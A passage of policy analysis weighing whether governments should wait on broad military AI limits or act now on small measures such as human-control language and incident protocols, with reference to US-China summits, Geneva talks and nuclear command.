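The case for waiting is strongest for broad limits. The American government thinks it is ahead and intends to stay there, so it would probably reject a cap on military AI or demand terms that China couldn't accept. Russia has shown that it will block even the word "negotiate". Pushing harder in the same forum could also produce a bad text. One draft in Geneva called for a document that would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and add new rules only where necessary. Governments could later have cited that document as proof that autonomous weapons needed no special limits.

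Waiting also has drawbacks, which depend on how armed forces adopt AI. If Perry World House is right that they build it into doctrine and routine over several years, safeguards will be easiest to add while armed forces are still designing those routines. Once officers have trained for years with a single AI model feeding every warning screen, restoring an independent source will require new equipment and new habits. Tefera and colleagues similarly argue that states should act before autonomous weapons are so embedded in military doctrine that no government can accept limits on them. It may already be too late to do this for simple attack drones, but it probably isn't for nuclear command.

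The frequency of the summits also favours acting now on small measures. Leaders who meet four times in a year need things to announce, and a precise sentence on human control would require them to give up little. Experts can draft that sentence in advance, along with a definition of an incident and a list of the officers who should take calls. The opportunity may not last, since the current good relations depend heavily on two men and could end with a dispute over Taiwan or chips.

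The case for trying something larger would be stronger if military officers joined the trade officials in the AI dialogue, if Congress made money for targeting software conditional on better checks, or if China issued a statement confirming what Bessent said about Shenzhen. The Chinese statement would be the easiest to obtain, and the first chance to ask for it is the Miami meeting in mid-December.
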